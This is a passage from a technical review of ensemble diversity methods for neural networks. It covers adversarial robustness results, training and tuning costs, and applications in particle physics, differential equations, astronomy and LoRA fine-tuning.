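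This reward is not enough alone because it depends only on the directions of the vectors. Members can satisfy the classification loss by giving the true class a probability of almost 100%, which leaves almost none to vary across the wrong classes. ADP therefore also rewards the entropy (spread) of the averaged prediction, which keeps some probability on the wrong classes. With the settings that Pang and colleagues used for three members and ten classes, their formula for the optimum gives the true class a probability of about 0.59, which makes the ensemble badly underconfident. In the CIFAR-100 tests in *DICE*, ADP had a calibration error of 0.211 before temperature scaling, compared with 0.075 for independent training.

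Three ResNet-20 networks trained with ADP on CIFAR-10 made slightly fewer errors on clean images than an independent ensemble (6.56% against 6.78%), although each member was worse. Both ensembles were also attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit. With a limit of 1% of the brightness range, accuracy was 23.4% with independent training and 48.4% with ADP. The entropy reward alone reached 43.2%, so about four-fifths of the improvement did not need the explicit diversity term. Pang and colleagues note that the entropy reward by itself makes members more diverse.

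### Misaligned gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise ensemble members for having similar input gradients. Their gradient-alignment loss is a smooth maximum of the cosine similarities between the gradients of each pair of members. They had to replace ReLU units with leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, because ReLU makes so many gradient entries zero that the penalty has almost no effect.

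The tests covered only transfer attacks, built on a separate ensemble of the same architecture. For five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks, which changed each pixel by up to 3%, rose from 8.6% to 50.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. In the same test, an existing defence that adds images altered to mislead another, already trained network to the training set reached 65.9% under attack and 87.9% on clean images. Combining the two methods gave 71.3% under attack and 84.7% on clean images.

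### Later tests with stronger attacks

Altered images that mislead one ensemble member often mislead another, even after diversity training with ADP or gradient alignment. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured this on ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. With ADP, between 60% and 70% of the attacks that succeeded on one member also succeeded on another. With gradient alignment, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members.

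Their own method, DVERGE, targets the fragile features directly. For example, it slightly alters a photograph of a cat until member 1 computes nearly the same features for it as for a photograph of a dog, although a person still sees a cat. The other members then train to classify the altered photograph as a cat, so they can't depend on the fragile pattern that member 1 associates with dogs. The members take turns in member 1's role, and only 3% to 6% of successful attacks carried over from one member to another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under direct attack remained quite low, because each member keeps fragile features of its own.

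*TRS* (2021) contains a more severe white-box test on CIFAR-10, with fifty PGD steps where Pang and colleagues had used ten. The columns give accuracy when each pixel may change by up to 1% or 2% of the brightness range:

| | Up to 1% | Up to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, as first reported with ten steps | 48.4% | 30.4% |
| ADP, fifty steps | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient alignment, fifty steps | 8.3% | 0.6% |
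| DVERGE, fifty steps | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, gradient penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, gradient and smoothness penalties | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Nearly all of ADP's apparent robustness disappeared. The *TRS* analysis also explains why misaligned gradients are not enough to stop attacks from transferring between members. A gradient describes the loss only very close to an image. If the loss surface bends sharply, two members' gradients can be orthogonal at the image but point the same way a short distance from it, where the attack ends up. The paper proves that transfer between two networks is limited when their gradients are dissimilar and their losses are also smooth, meaning that the gradients change slowly. TRS therefore adds a penalty on the largest gradient it can find near each training image. It also penalises the absolute value of the cosine between members' gradients, because penalising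 the cosine itself would reward members whose gradients point in opposite directions and which therefore contradict each other.

Smoothness is a property of each network separately, so much of the gain from 0.0% to 50.5% comes from better members. Still, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that none of the networks in ADP, DVERGE or TRS ensembles is robust on its own. It also describes a stronger attack on ensembles that pick one member at random for each prediction. On DVERGE and TRS ensembles used this way, the attack reduced accuracy far more than a standard one did.

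The usual defence against white-box attacks is adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to fool it. This tends to reduce accuracy on clean images and needs larger networks. Yang and colleagues combined it with DVERGE and got higher clean accuracy and better resistance to transfer attacks than with adversarial training alone, but less resistance to white-box attacks that make large changes to an image. They suggest that a network has limited capacity, which it must divide between robust features and varied fragile ones. Later ensemble defences have also moved towards adversarial training, according to the literature reviews in *LOTOS* (2024) and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025).

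### Misleading cues

If every boat in the training set is on water, all the ensemble members may learn to rely on the water and then fail together on a boat in a car park. Both the water and the hull predict the training labels, so a diversity objective needs images on which the two cues conflict.

A method called agree to disagree (A2D) uses unlabelled images from outside the training distribution for this purpose. Members train as usual on the labelled images, and on the unlabelled ones each pair of members minimises

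$$-\ln\Big[p_1(\hat y)\big(1-p_2(\hat y)\big)+p_2(\hat y)\big(1-p_1(\hat y)\big)\Big]$$

where ŷ is the class that one of the two members considers most likely, and p₁ and p₂ are the members' probabilities. If each member drew a class at random from its own prediction, the bracket would be the probability that exactly one of them drew ŷ. When both members give ŷ a probability of 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. When one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the bracket is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20.

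Two members that both rely on water to recognise boats would agree on all unlabelled photographs of empty water and of boats on land, and so incur a high loss. If one switches to the shape of the hull, they disagree on every such photograph and still fit the training labels. Averaging their opposite predictions doesn't show which cue is better, so someone has to find that out.

A2D needs a suitable set of unlabelled images, which is hard to find for a collection as broad as ImageNet. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, removed that requirement with a method called SED, which applies the A2D loss to the training images themselves and gives harder images more weight. An image's weight is the ensemble's loss on it divided by the square of the batch's average loss. When the average is 0.5, an image with a loss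 of 2 gets a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.4. At the start of training, when predictions over the 1,000 classes are close to random and every loss is about 6.9, each weight is only about 0.14. By giving easy images less weight, SED avoids much of the harm that Abe and colleagues traced to disagreement on images the ensemble already classifies correctly.

Rubinstein and colleagues kept a large pretrained image network frozen except for its last two layers and trained several versions of those layers on ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because earlier networks misclassified them, and ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The last column is for corrupted images at the highest strength:

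| | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 85.4% | 37.9% | 44.7% | 38.5% |
| Five, independent | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| Five, A2D | 85.1% | 37.8% | 45.2% | 40.3% |
| Five, SED | 85.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 40.7% |
| Fifty, independent, varied training settings | 85.5% | 42.5% | 48.5% | 39.0% |
| Fifty, SED | 83.6% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 39.3% |

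Five SED members did as well on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as fifty independently trained members with varied training settings. Fifty SED members did much better on both sets but lost almost two points on ordinary images. A2D was less accurate than independent training on ImageNet-R, even though its unlabelled images came from that set.

It is less clear that SED works by finding better cues, because some member should then do well on its own. Rubinstein and colleagues reported the accuracy of the best single member on each test set. The best of the fifty SED members reached 39.0% on ImageNet-A, barely above the 37.9% of an ordinary network, so the improvement to 50.6% came from averaging. The gain on corrupted images may not come from diversity either, because the best of five independent members with varied training settings also reached 40.7%. The frozen layers also leave independent members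 little room to differ, so they are a weaker baseline than fully separate networks. With a frozen ResNet-18 and only the last layer trained, SED's accuracy was within 0.2 points of the independent ensemble's on every test set.

SED improved the detection of unfamiliar images. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the averaged confidence with a predictive diversity score, which is the sum over classes of the highest probability that any member gives to each class. The score is 1 when two members are certain of the same class and 2 when they are certain of different classes. With five SED members, AUROC was 97.7% on plant photographs from iNaturalist and 94.1% on OpenImages, compared with 96.9% and 92.3% for independent members with varied settings, scored by averaged confidence.

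These figures come from the SED ensemble that best detected unfamiliar classes. It classified 82.9% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. The SED ensemble that best detected corrupted images reached an AUROC of 89.4% at the highest corruption strength, against 86.1% for the independent ensemble, but its accuracy on ordinary images was only 1.0%. Its five members gave five different answers to practically every image, so it could be used as a detector only alongside a separate classifier.

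## What the methods cost to build, train and tune

Diversity objectives rarely improve accuracy by more than about a point, so the extra work they require matters. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *Something for (almost) nothing*, argue that the gains are too modest to justify more complicated code, more computing and memory, and extensive tuning. They were proposing a rival method designed to avoid all three, so their claims need checking against the original papers.

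The costs they attribute to each method are narrower than the general claim:

| | Very different code | Much more computing | Extensive tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | yes | yes | yes |
| Feature-space WGD | yes | no | no |
| Second-order PAC-Bayes objective | yes | no | no |
| Agree to disagree (A2D) | yes | yes | no |

They also note that the PAC-Bayes objective needs two gradient evaluations per example, but they don't list it among the methods that need much more computing.

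The gains from training for diversity are modest. On CIFAR-100, DICE gained 0.5 to 1.1 points in its own paper and 0.3 in an outside test, and feature-space WGD gained 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. The work and compute needed to build, train and tune the methods vary much more.

### Members that must train together

Someone who wants five independent members can run the same training script five times with different random seeds. The jobs can run on different machines in different weeks. If one crashes, only that one has to restart, and adding a sixth member later takes one more run.

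The members of a standard deep ensemble can be trained separately because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, the objective is a sum with one part for each member, so minimising each part separately minimises the whole. A diversity term depends on several members at once, so computing one member's gradient requires information from the others at every training step.

The amount of information varies widely between methods. The table estimates how many numbers each member has to send at every step, for Wide ResNet-16-4 networks on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128 images:

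| Method | What each member sends | Numbers per step |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes objective | Its probability for the true class of each image | 128 |
| Function-space WGD | Its logits | 12,800 |
| Feature-space WGD | Gradients for its features and for the shared classifier, and five projected features | 58,473 |
| DICE | The average and spread of each feature | 65,536 |
| Weight-space WGD | All its weights | 2.7 million |
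| Weight-space SVGD | All its weights and their gradients | 5.4 million |

The amount of data exchanged is rarely a problem. Machines that share the training of one network routinely exchange a gradient for every weight at every step, which here is also 2.7 million numbers. Yashima and colleagues made this comparison and found the communication overhead of feature-space WGD negligible with about ten members.

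The harder requirement is that the members stay synchronized. Feature-space WGD exchanges data three times per step, so a run of 300 epochs (passes through the training set) has about 350,000 exchanges. At each exchange, every member waits for the slowest one, and if one machine fails, they all stop. This may hardly matter to a research group with one server of identical GPUs, but a group that runs jobs on whatever machines are free can no longer train its ensembles that way.

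A2D, as Pitas and Arbel describe it, trains one new member at a time and makes it disagree with the earlier ones. The members therefore don't need to be synchronized, but training five takes at least five times as long as training one, however many machines are available.

### How much new code

The PAC-Bayes objective needs the least new code because it adds only one term to the loss. In the tighter version, Masegosa treats the factor that multiplies the variance as a constant when computing gradients, because differentiating through it caused numerical problems.

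Feature-space WGD changes back-propagation only in how it computes the gradient at the features. It adds a shared classifier, a prior on the features, a matrix decomposition that finds the projection directions, and the repulsion. Yashima and colleagues published their code.

DICE needs many more extra weights during training. Each member gets an extra layer that predicts how much noise to add to its features, and a table of class centres for the information bottleneck. With ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, these add about 10,600 weights to a member's 470,000 and can be discarded after training. All pairs of members share one discriminator, which has four layers and takes the class as an extra input. For five members, it has about 220,000 weights, almost half as many as a ResNet-32.

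DICE also has to store past features, because its discriminator needs several other images of the same class for every image. A batch of 128 images from 100 classes contains 1.28 images of each class on average, and about 28% of the images are the only one of their class. *DICE* therefore keeps four recent feature vectors per class for each member and updates them after every step. The stored features take up little memory, but the code that manages them can contain bugs.

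### Computing time

Yashima and colleagues timed feature-space WGD with ten Wide ResNet-16-4 networks on four A100 GPUs. An epoch took about 17 seconds, against 16 for independent training, which comes to 85 minutes instead of 80 over 300 epochs. Because the epoch times are rounded, the true overhead could be anywhere from zero to 13%. Even at 13%, Pitas and Arbel were right to leave this method off their list of computationally demanding ones.

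The overhead is small because the repulsion acts on features, which are far fewer than weights. Let M be the number of members, B the batch size, D the number of weights in a member and H the number of features. Each step takes on the order of MBD operations for back-propagation and M²BH for finding the projection directions. With M = 10, B = 100, D = 10 million and H = 1,000, that is 10 billion and 10 million operations. The computation for the repulsion grows with the square of the ensemble size, but on one machine it would take as long as back-propagation only at about 10,000 members. With one GPU per member, back-propagation time does not depend on the number of members, so the repulsion would take as long at about 100 members. The measured overhead of 6% is well above the calculated 0.1%, presumably because of communication and waiting.

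*Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-informed Neural Networks* derives the same quadratic growth for networks that solve differential equations, and its measured running times fit the calculation. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reduces the computation for both parts by repelling only small final layers on top of a frozen network. Ten such layers on 512 features and ten classes have 51,300 trainable parameters in total. The method also needs an extra batch of inputs at each training step to compare the members' outputs.

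In DICE, the number of pairs of members grows from 10 in an ensemble of five to 45 in an ensemble of ten. All pairs share one discriminator, so each new member adds only 256 weights to it per feature, or 16,384 for ResNet-32. Ramé and Cord found training more stable with four discriminator steps for every step of the members. This increases the computing less than fourfold, because the extra steps can reuse features that the members have already computed and only draw new noise around them.

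Under the published settings, the discriminator processes four noisy same-input pairs and sixteen same-class pairs for each image and each pair of members in every step. In a five-member ensemble, it does about half as much arithmetic as the members themselves if every step covers all ten pairs of members, and about 5% as much if each image contributes only one randomly chosen pair of members. The real slowdown is probably smaller than the higher estimate suggests, since GPUs handle large batches of simple layers efficiently. Ramé and Cord acknowledge that the adversarial procedure adds operations during training, but it adds none to prediction.

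### Does the PAC-Bayes objective need two gradients?

Pitas and Arbel's remark fits one of Masegosa's two algorithms better than the other. The variational algorithm learns a continuous distribution over weights. At each step it draws two networks from this distribution to estimate the variance and back-propagates through both.

The ensemble algorithm needs no networks beyond its members. Like independent training, it runs each member forward once and backward once per training step. It also averages the members' probabilities between the two passes, and the variance term changes only the starting value of each member's back-propagation.

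An extra forward pass may be necessary when all the members share one GPU. No member can start its backward pass until every member has finished its forward pass, so the GPU must either hold the intermediate results of all the members at once or run each member forward a second time. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so repeating the forward pass raises the compute per image from about three forward passes' worth to four. The same choice arises with any method that compares members during training, which gives some support to the complaint about memory.

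### Settings to tune

DICE has by far the most new settings. The table leaves out ordinary ones such as the learning rate and weight decay, which independent training also needs:

| Method | New settings | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | Diversity weight δ | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.22 and 0.25 for two to six members on CIFAR-100; 0.1 for four on CIFAR-10 |
| | Ramp-up of δ | From zero to full strength over 80 epochs |
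| | Bottleneck schedule | log β falls from 100 to 1 over 300 epochs on CIFAR-100, and from 100 to 2 over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 |
| | Discriminator learning rate | 0.005 on CIFAR-100, 0.003 on CIFAR-10 |
| | Discriminator steps per member step | 4 |
| | Same-class pairs per same-input pair | 4 on CIFAR-100, 2 on CIFAR-10 |
| | Noisy samples per feature vector | 4 |
| | Noise schedule | Fixed until epoch 100, then falls to the level each member predicts by epoch 250 |
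| | Clipping threshold for the density ratio | 10 |
| Feature-space WGD | Shape of the prior | Cauchy |
| | Scale of the prior, 1/σ² | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| | Number of projection directions | 3 to 5 |
| Weight-space WGD | Kernel width and strength of the repulsion | Median heuristic for the width |
| PAC-Bayes objective | Upper limit on the probabilities, p_max | 1 for classification |

Pitas and Arbel are therefore right about the tuning of DICE. Trying three values for each of its first four settings would mean training 81 ensembles. Ramé and Cord took many values from earlier papers and tuned the new ones on a held-out 5% of the training data.

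The best settings don't carry over well between datasets or ensemble sizes. With four members, the best δ was twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, and several other settings also differed, although the datasets are similar. The best δ also rises with the number of members. It was 0.1 for two networks and 0.22 for five, so tuning with two networks to save compute would have given too low a value for five. Calibration error was particularly sensitive to δ. Leaving out the bottleneck to reduce the number of settings made training unstable.

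For feature-space WGD, the main setting to tune is the scale of the prior. The median heuristic sets the kernel width, and the number of projection directions hardly affected accuracy. The best scale for an ensemble of ten Wide ResNets was five times larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so a new dataset probably needs its own search.

Searching over prior scales takes far more compute than the repulsion does. One run of ten networks takes about 5.7 GPU-hours at the measured speed, including about 0.3 for the repulsion. Trying five prior scales before the final run would add 28 GPU-hours.

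Repulsion between weights has at least two settings to tune, its strength and the kernel width, as in the version by D'Angelo and Fortuin. The repulsive ensembles of Wild and colleagues add a third, the strength of the random noise in each update.

The PAC-Bayes objective has almost nothing to tune in classification. A constant c in the bound changes only the strength of the weight penalty, which users tune anyway, and Masegosa set it to 1. But users also can't weaken the variance term when it does harm. Abe and colleagues added an adjustable weight to that term in their experiments, which gives users another setting to tune.

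### An illustrative budget for DICE

The strongest practical argument for DICE is that a smaller ensemble can replace a larger one. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-32, five DICE networks reached 78.41% accuracy and seven independent networks reached 78.36%. The difference is five test images, so the two are effectively tied:

| | Five DICE networks | Seven independent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.41% | 78.36% |
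| Weights | 2.36 million | 3.29 million |
| Operations per query | 0.70 billion | 0.98 billion |
| Networks to train, settings already known | 5 | 7 |
| Networks to train, after a search over five values of δ | 30 | 7 |

DICE saves two forward passes on every query. Whether this repays the cost of training depends on how many queries the ensemble answers.

As an illustration, training one network for 300 epochs on 50,000 images processes 15 million images. A forward and a backward pass take about as much compute as three forward passes, so training one network takes as much as answering 45 million queries with it. Searching over five diversity weights means training five ensembles of five networks, and the final run on all the data adds five more networks, for a total of 30. That is 23 more than the seven networks independent training needs, or about 1.04 billion forward passes. DICE saves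 two passes per query, so it makes up for the extra training after about 520 million queries. A service that classifies a million images a day would reach that point in about 17 months.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Queries before DICE breaks even |
|---|---|
| Search over five values, then a final run | 520 million |
| The same, with the higher estimate of the discriminator's cost | 870 million |
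| Keep the best ensemble from the search, with no final run | 405 million |
| No search, discriminator not counted | None, because DICE trains two fewer networks |
| No search, with the higher estimate of the discriminator's cost | About 14 million |

DICE looks much better when the members share their early layers. Eight DICE branches reached 78.60% accuracy with 0.44 billion operations per query, while ten independent networks reached 78.59% with 1.41 billion. With the same search over five values, and without counting the discriminator, this version breaks even after about 57 million queries. Most of the saving in computation comes from sharing layers, but eight branches trained without DICE reached only 77.60%.

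The budget assumes that a search over δ alone is enough. Someone who also has to tune the discriminator would need many more runs, and Dereka and colleagues never got DICE to converge on ImageNet. The budget also leaves out the time spent writing and debugging the code. A user who cares about the last half point of accuracy more than compute might still choose DICE, because the accuracy of independently trained ensembles levels off as they grow. Ten independent ResNet-32 networks reached 78.59%, and six DICE networks reached 78.83%.

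### Tuning the members together

Tuning these methods takes a lot of compute because every candidate setting requires training a whole ensemble. With independent training, people usually tune a single network. Trying ten values of weight decay for a four-member ensemble then takes 10 training runs for the search and 4 for the final ensemble, whereas judging each value by the ensemble's performance takes 40.

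Fredsgaard and Schmidt measured in 2025 what this extra computing gains when the members have no diversity term. The best weight decay tended to be lower for an ensemble than for a single network, which fits the idea that averaging can absorb some overfitting. The benefits were uneven:

| Task | Error, tuned on one network | Error, tuned on the ensemble | ECE, tuned on one network | ECE, tuned on the ensemble |
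|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four image networks | 4.09% | 4.12% | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Forest cover, eight networks | 3.31% | 3.16% | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The joint search minimised NLL, which combines error and calibration. On CIFAR-10 it improved calibration and left the error unchanged, while on forest cover it reduced the error but made calibration worse.

Fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction and using the ensemble's loss to decide when to stop training are two kinds of joint tuning that add almost no computation and need no further training. Stopping on the ensemble's loss gave the clearest gain in tests, and temperature scaling afterwards added no significant benefit. Members that train on separate machines could still be stopped this way. Each would save its predictions on the held-out data after every epoch, and a short script would later average them to find the best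 stopping point.

Joint tuning requires some data that no member trains on. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared three ways of holding it out. A shared set allows a direct test of the whole ensemble but removes the same training images from every member. Giving each member its own held-out set lets the ensemble as a whole train on all the data, but leaves no images for testing the members together. This method did worst for early stopping. In the third method, each member shared half of its held-out set with one neighbour and half with another, so that pairs could be tested. This helped on some tasks when a large part of the data was held out. In most of their temperature-scaling tests, a shared set of 1% to 5% of the data worked best.

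Methods that compare members during training give every member the same batches, so all members have to hold out the same images. On a small dataset, this is a further disadvantage that independent training can partly avoid.

Forms of joint tuning that take little compute also raise the standard that a diversity objective has to meet. An independent ensemble can stop training based on its averaged loss, without a discriminator, kernel or synchronised training. A fair comparison would use this stopping rule for both methods and count the compute used to search for the diversity settings.

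## Where the methods are used and which cheaper alternatives compete

Repulsive ensembles are used in particle physics, cosmology and astronomy, where the networks are often small enough that training many of them together takes little extra effort. Compared with independent training, repulsion greatly improves the error bars on some problems and makes almost no difference on others.

### Particle physics

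Physicists simulate collisions at the Large Hadron Collider by calculating an amplitude for each possible outcome, which determines how likely that outcome is. The calculation can be slow, so they train a network, called a surrogate, to predict the squared amplitude from the particles' momenta. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, trained ensembles of surrogates on simulated collisions in which two gluons produce two photons and a gluon. Each network predicts the squared amplitude and its own likely error. The M members together minimise

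$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln p(A_b\mid x_b,w_i)+\frac{\beta}{N}\,\frac{\sum_j k(f_i,\hat f_j)}{\sum_j k(\hat f_i,\hat f_j)}+\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{2N\sigma^2}\right]$$

Here x_b is a collision, A_b its squared amplitude and f_i the list of member i's predictions for a batch of B collisions. N is the number of training examples, and β sets the strength of the repulsion. The first term is the NLL and the last is weight decay. In the middle term, the hats mark values that back-propagation treats as constants. The fraction always equals 1 because its numerator and denominator contain the same numbers, so it affects training only through its gradient, which is the WGD repulsion between the members' outputs.

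Bahl and colleagues varied β from 0 (no repulsion) to 10, and the training set from about 13,000 to 880,000 collisions. β changed the size of the predicted uncertainties only with fewer than about 110,000 collisions. The formula suggests this is because the factor 1/N makes the repulsion about 67 times weaker with the largest training set than with the smallest, while the NLL term is an average and keeps its scale. Even with little data, repulsion had no clear benefit, and the ensemble's average error varied least between repeated runs when β was 0.

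Repulsion also can't correct an error that every member makes. Networks with one hidden layer of 32 units overestimated the amplitude on 55% of the collisions, and the errors were worst for the largest amplitudes, where training data are sparse. Neither averaging the members nor training ten times as long reduced this bias. Networks with three layers of 128 units had almost no bias overall.

The error bars improved because of a change unrelated to diversity. If 100 members each have an independent random error of about 0.1, their average has an error of about 0.01. Each member still predicts an error of 0.1, so the average of their predicted errors is about ten times the ensemble's actual error. Bahl and colleagues trained one additional network to predict the error of the ensemble's average, which made the error bars much more accurate on data without noise. On noisy data, the average of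 the members' predicted errors was already accurate.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* also reports uses of repulsive ensembles in cosmology and in calibrating calorimeters, the detectors that measure a particle's energy by absorbing it. In calorimeter calibration, the networks estimate the energy from clusters of neighbouring detector cells. The review compares methods on a toy problem with two interlocking classes of points. Over ten random seeds, ensembles of ten small networks had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.041 with repulsion and 0.052 without. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds for the ensembles without repulsion, which was 0.019. A single Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its weights, reached 0.032.

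### Differential equations

Physics-informed networks learn a curve that fits some measurements and also obeys a differential equation. The equation often has an unknown constant, which the network estimates at the same time. *Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-informed Neural Networks* contains the strongest published case for repulsion over independent training. The table gives the error of the averaged prediction and the log-likelihood per test point, which is higher when the members' spread covers the measured values:

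| Equation | Members | Error, independent | Error, repulsive | Log-likelihood, independent | Log-likelihood, repulsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 50 | 0.62 | 0.61 | −60,600 | −4.1 |
| Damped oscillator | 25 | 0.059 | 0.061 | −1,500 | −2.0 |
| Advection (a pattern that moves at constant speed) | 25 | 0.125 | 0.121 | −86 | −3.3 |

The averaged predictions are equally accurate with and without repulsion, but the error bars differ. Without repulsion, the members agreed almost exactly on a slightly wrong curve, so the test measurements fell far outside the spread of their predictions.

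Random starts produce plenty of variety in image classifiers, which can fit their training data in many ways. But a network that obeys the equation for exponential growth, df/dt = λf, can only produce curves of the form f₀e^(λt). Only f₀ and λ remain to be fitted, and one pair of values fits the measurements best, so members with different random starts end up with nearly the same curve. The paper likewise suggests that the loss term for the equation discourages diversity.

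In theory, the repulsion should come from a single density estimate over the members' outputs at all the measured points and their estimates of λ. This version had a log-likelihood of −48 on the growth equation, because a kernel density estimate from 50 members is poor in that many dimensions. The version in the table, which did best, estimates a separate one-dimensional density for each output and for λ. This ignores the correlations between outputs and makes the repulsion too strong, so the method divides it by the square root of the number of measurements, a factor the paper justifies only by a loose analogy. On the growth equation, this version tended to exaggerate the uncertainty of the curve.

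All three equations are simple and have one or two unknown constants. Whether the gains carry over to complicated, high-dimensional equations remains open.

### Sorting telescope detections

Astronomers look for supernovae by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one. Most of what remains is artefacts from poor alignment, cosmic rays or faulty pixels. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory will produce far too many detections for people to check, so a classifier has to decide which are real. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, compared several ways to get calibrated probabilities from a small image network with three convolutional layers. They tested on 4,820 detections from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii:

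| | NLL | Brier score | ECE | Correlation of uncertainty with signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.453 | 0.074 | 0.063 | – |
| One network, dropout at prediction | 0.334 | 0.069 | 0.041 | −0.239 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.314 | 0.065 | 0.054 | −0.290 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 0.308 | 0.065 | 0.051 | −0.271 |
| Two networks, dropout at prediction | 0.292 | 0.063 | 0.038 | −0.296 |

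Repulsion barely improved NLL and ECE and left the Brier score unchanged. Uncertainty should be larger for faint signals. The last column measures this, and more negative values are better. The repulsive ensemble did slightly worse than the independent one on this measure.

Dropout switches off random units, normally only during training. The method in the last row also keeps it on at prediction, so each pass gives a different answer and two networks produce many predictions. Its lead may not come from dropout alone, because the two networks also choose training examples for each other, each passing on those with a low loss. This protects them from wrong labels, and the training set contains some real supernovae labelled as artefacts. The ensembles in the table were trained without this selection.

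### Why scientists accept the cost

Training these ensembles takes little computation partly because the networks are small. A surrogate with three layers of 128 units and about 30 inputs has roughly 37,000 weights. The largest ensemble that Bahl and colleagues trained had 128 such networks and fewer than 5 million weights in total, less than half as many as a single ResNet-18. The repulsion compares one predicted number per example, so it adds little computation.

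Physicists train larger ensembles, however, with 25, 50 or 128 members where image researchers usually train five or ten. Repulsion has a Bayesian justification only in the limit of many members, so these applications come closer to meeting that condition. On the growth equation, the uncertainty estimates kept improving as the ensemble grew, while the error of the average prediction stayed flat.

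Physicists also need the error bar. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* describes a measurement without one as scientifically incomplete, and a surrogate can replace an exact calculation only if someone knows how wrong it may be, whereas an image classifier with slightly poor calibration is usually still useful. For these reasons the extra effort can be worthwhile, but none of the papers compares the benefit of repulsion with the effort it takes. The review also found that none of the methods it tested gave reliable error bars outside the range of the training data, where a physicist looking for new effects may need them most.

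### Ensembles of fine-tuned large models

Few people can afford to train several large models from scratch, but many can fine-tune one model several times. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. With thin matrices of width 8, the correction to a 768 × 768 matrix has 12,288 trainable parameters, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. All the fine-tuned versions start from the same pretrained weights, so there is more reason to train them to differ.

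Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*, train four LoRA versions of one model together. Their method, IBDR, is meant to reward the same quantity as ADP, the squared volume spanned by the members' probabilities for the wrong classes. The published formula adds this volume to a loss that training minimises, which would make the versions more alike. The stated aim is the opposite, so the sign is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

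IBDR is also designed to keep the versions in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Each training step adds random noise to a version's weights, moves them slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and computes the gradient there. That gradient updates the version's original weights. Each step therefore needs two gradient computations, about twice the back-propagation of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA reduces the storage an ensemble needs but does not speed up its predictions, which take four passes through the full model because the corrections sit inside its attention layers.

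The tests used ViT-B/16, an image model, on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, and the language model LLaMA-2-7B on six sets of common-sense questions. The table gives averages over the tasks:

| | Images, accuracy | Images, ECE | Questions, accuracy | Questions, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA version | 72.0% | 0.17 | 77.7% | 0.181 |
| Independent ensemble | 67.0% | 0.20 | 77.3% | 0.193 |
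| SVGD | 70.9% | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| IBDR | 73.8% | 0.14 | 79.7% | 0.123 |

IBDR did best among these methods on all four measures, but its accuracy gain on images over a single LoRA version is about two percentage points, not the five that the reported averages imply. Pham and colleagues report an average of 68.4% for the single version, although the 19 accuracies they list for it average 72.0%.

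The independent ensemble is also a suspiciously weak baseline. On an object-counting task, it reached 46.6%, against 82.9% for a single LoRA version. Averaging similar models can't plausibly lose 36 points, so the ensemble's members were probably much worse than the single version. Pham and colleagues credit the interaction between versions for IBDR's lead of more than five points over a Bayesian method that seeks flat regions of the loss without a diversity term. That method averaged 68.2%, which is also below a single LoRA version.

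The language results have more believable baselines. IBDR gained 1.9 points of accuracy over a single version and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by about a third. BLoB, which learns an average and a spread for the LoRA weights and has no diversity term, reached 78.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.121, so most of the calibration gain is available without a diversity term.

The eight adapters that Lin and colleagues trained together also improved without a diversity term, once each had a small individual loss.

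### Random labels on unlabelled data

The PAC-Bayes objective loses its effect once the members fit the training set, because the variance between their predictions there falls to almost zero. Pitas and Arbel instead create variance on unlabelled images. Their method, nu-ensembles, gives each member a different random label for the same unlabelled image, then trains each member separately on the correctly labelled images and its own randomly labelled ones.

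Suppose there are c classes and K members, with K no larger than c, and each member fits its random labels perfectly. The variance of the members' probabilities for the true class then has a known average, even though nobody knows the true class:

1. The K labels for an image are all different, so the true one is among them with probability K/c.
2. If it is, one member gives the true class a probability of 1 and the others give it 0. The mean is 1/K, and the variance is

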